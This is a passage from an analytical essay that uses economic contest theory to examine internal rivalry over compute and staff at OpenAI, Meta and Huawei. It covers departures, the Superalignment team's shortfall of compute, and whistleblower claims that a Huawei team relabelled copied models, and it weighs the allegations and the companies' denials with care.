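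Frequent rankings could also encourage effort, as regular fresh starts do in the models of repeated contests. A team whose project loses at OpenAI can try again within two months. But if the same projects come first each time, the other teams may stop trying. Chen did not say how often the order changes.

Employees outside the main projects gave a less favourable account. The Financial Times interviewed ten current and former employees for a February 2026 article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said those not working on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. The teams working on the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee said anyone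 outside the "main bets" felt like "a second-class citizen".

The best-known dispute was over a technical approach. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study continuous learning, in which models keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to Tworek said the company's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026, after seven years.

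Both men could have been reasoning sensibly. Even if they agreed about Tworek's idea, they could have disagreed about its budget because they gave the main approach different chances of success. Suppose Tworek's approach had a 10% chance of success, independently of the main one, and OpenAI needed only one of them to work. Someone who gives the main approach a 50% chance should be willing to spend up to 5% of the value of success on Tworek's. Someone who gives the main approach a 90% chance should spend at most 1%.

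Chen rejected the employees' description, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects proposed by researchers themselves. He had said in the earlier interview that exploration uses more compute than training the final models, which Denain and Wu's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024 supports. But experiments on language models also count as exploration, so Chen could be right about the total even if researchers in other fields were getting very little compute.

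Chen's main example of a bold bet was reasoning, which OpenAI had backed when few others believed in it. Tworek, who led that work, said in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) that high-risk research had since become hard to do at OpenAI and that the large AI companies had all become more conservative.

Several former employees attributed the change to pressure from Google and Anthropic. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that OpenAI later decided to close its Sora app to free compute for coding and business products. These decisions fit the models' prediction that a lab will keep fewer approaches as its experiments become more expensive. However, a shortage of revenue could also explain them, and they don't show that competition between OpenAI's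 teams made any team faster.

Safety research had to compete for the same budget. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team got far less than that, through the regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

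Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, we would expect something like this when safety work competes with work that is easier to measure. A fixed share of compute protects a team from having to prove its value each quarter, but only if the company keeps its promise. OpenAI may also have been short of compute for everyone, and the sources don't describe a rival team that took Superalignment's share. The case is evidence that safety research lost a contest for resources, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test to win such a contest.

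### Meta's separate laboratory

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer. Wang's team, TBD Lab, worked in a closed-off space next to Zuckerberg's office. By autumn Wang was in conflict with two longtime executives, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), a summary of a New York Times report. The executives wanted his team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve advertising and users' feeds, but Wang wanted to catch up with competitors' models before working on products.

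The Times also reported that Meta had asked one of those executives, Andrew Bosworth, to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, to pay for Wang's team. Meta disputes this. If the report is true, it fits the prediction that units in one company will treat each other's funding as their own loss. But the units had different jobs, and the reported quarrel was about what Meta should do first, so the episode isn't evidence of whether two teams with the same task would work harder.

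Giving Wang's team its own space resembles the isolation that Fosfuri and Rønde recommend for radical research. It may have protected the team's work from the product divisions, but it evidently didn't prevent resentment. The Times described an us-versus-them mentality among the new recruits, which their unusually high status could have caused even if they had sat with everyone else.

Another Meta unit shows how unhappy people can become when given work they consider beneath them. Applied AI, with 6,500 people, was supposed to support Zuckerberg's AI plans, and some of its engineers ended up labelling data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff called the unit "the gulag" and that one employee took over a company-wide livestream to insult an executive. A lab that plans to move a losing team to routine work for the winner should expect some of the same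 anger. However, these engineers had not lost a contest, and the reorganization, which even Meta's chief technology officer called "atrocious", might have upset people under any system of rewards.

None of these accounts of Google, OpenAI and Meta describes a team that weakened its testing to beat another team in the same company. An earlier dispute at Meta did concern inflated results. In April 2025, the company promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high position on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, but the version it had entered was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Meta denied separate rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The tournament models predict shortcuts like choosing a special version for a public ranking, but Meta was competing there with other companies, which would have been enough reason to do it.

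### Rival teams at Huawei

The most detailed allegation linking internal rivalry to corner-cutting concerns the Chinese company Huawei and remains unproven. On July 4, 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, one of Huawei's language models. According to Zhang (2025), the analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between certain parameters of that model and those of Qwen 2.5, a smaller model from Alibaba. Huawei's published code also contained an Alibaba copyright notice.

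Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports, and that the lab had made important innovations of its own. It also said that it had referred to other open-source code in accordance with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Its use of that code could explain the copyright notice even if the lab didn't copy a trained model.

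A day later, someone who claimed to work on Huawei's large models published a long letter in Chinese, *盘古之殇* (roughly, "The Sorrow of Pangu"). The writer accused a rival group in the same lab, which had started out with small models, of repeatedly relabelling other companies' models as Huawei's. In one case, the group presented a model with 135 billion parameters as an improved version of a model from the writer's team, with scores about ten points higher after brief training. The writer claimed that it was really an enlarged Alibaba model. It had 82 layers, while the team's original had 107, and its code still used Alibaba's name for the model.

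According to the letter, the group received commendations and bonuses for this result, then handed maintenance of the model to the writer's team. That team had to document the origin of every model, while the other group seemed exempt. Some colleagues wanted to report what they had found, but managers reportedly stopped them because the good results benefited the managers too.

If the account is accurate, it fits the shortcut model closely, because the reward depended on measured performance and the expected penalty was close to zero. The account also fits Wu and Bayer's point that a manager can gain from a shortcut without taking it. The writer's colleagues were in a good position to notice the copying because they knew their own model well.

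One detail that fits less well is the writer's claim that disguising the origin of Pangu Pro MoE took more compute than training a similar model from scratch. Doing so makes sense only if it is faster or more certain to succeed. Otherwise, the claim is a reason to doubt either the allegation or the writer's estimate.

Other reasons for caution are that the writer belonged to the team that lost out, relied partly on colleagues' accounts, and published no internal records. The writer also conceded that HonestAGI's analysis might not be strong enough. Huawei's denial came before the letter and concerned only Pangu Pro MoE, so it doesn't answer the claims about other models. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports both the anonymous allegation and Huawei's denial but does not establish which is right.

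Outside competition could also explain much of the alleged behaviour. The letter describes intense pressure from managers as Alibaba and other Chinese companies pulled ahead, and a single team under that pressure might also have copied a model. The internal contest would add a reason for the copying to spread, because an honest team looks worse beside a group that appears to have gained ten points in a few weeks.

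The letter also describes a deliberate contest, which the writer calls a "horse race". Each group had built its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into the pieces a language model reads. Managers compared the two, found no clear winner, and chose the rival group's to have a single standard. By then the writer's team had trained one model with its own tokenizer, so Huawei ended up with two models of the same generation that split text differently. The contest duplicated work without revealing which tokenizer was better, which can easily happen when two entries are similarly good. This is one person's account of one company, so it doesn't show how common such contests are at Chinese AI firms.

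Later, the two groups reportedly worked in parallel on 718-billion-parameter models. The writer's colleagues trained theirs from scratch and ran into many problems, while the other group allegedly started from a model by DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The writer says managers would have stopped the from-scratch project if its leader had not insisted on continuing.

The writer valued that project partly because it showed that a very large model could be trained from scratch on Huawei's own chips. A copied model could have scored higher without showing that. If Huawei wanted to know what its chips could do, it needed to require both groups to train from scratch and check that they had done so before comparing their scores.
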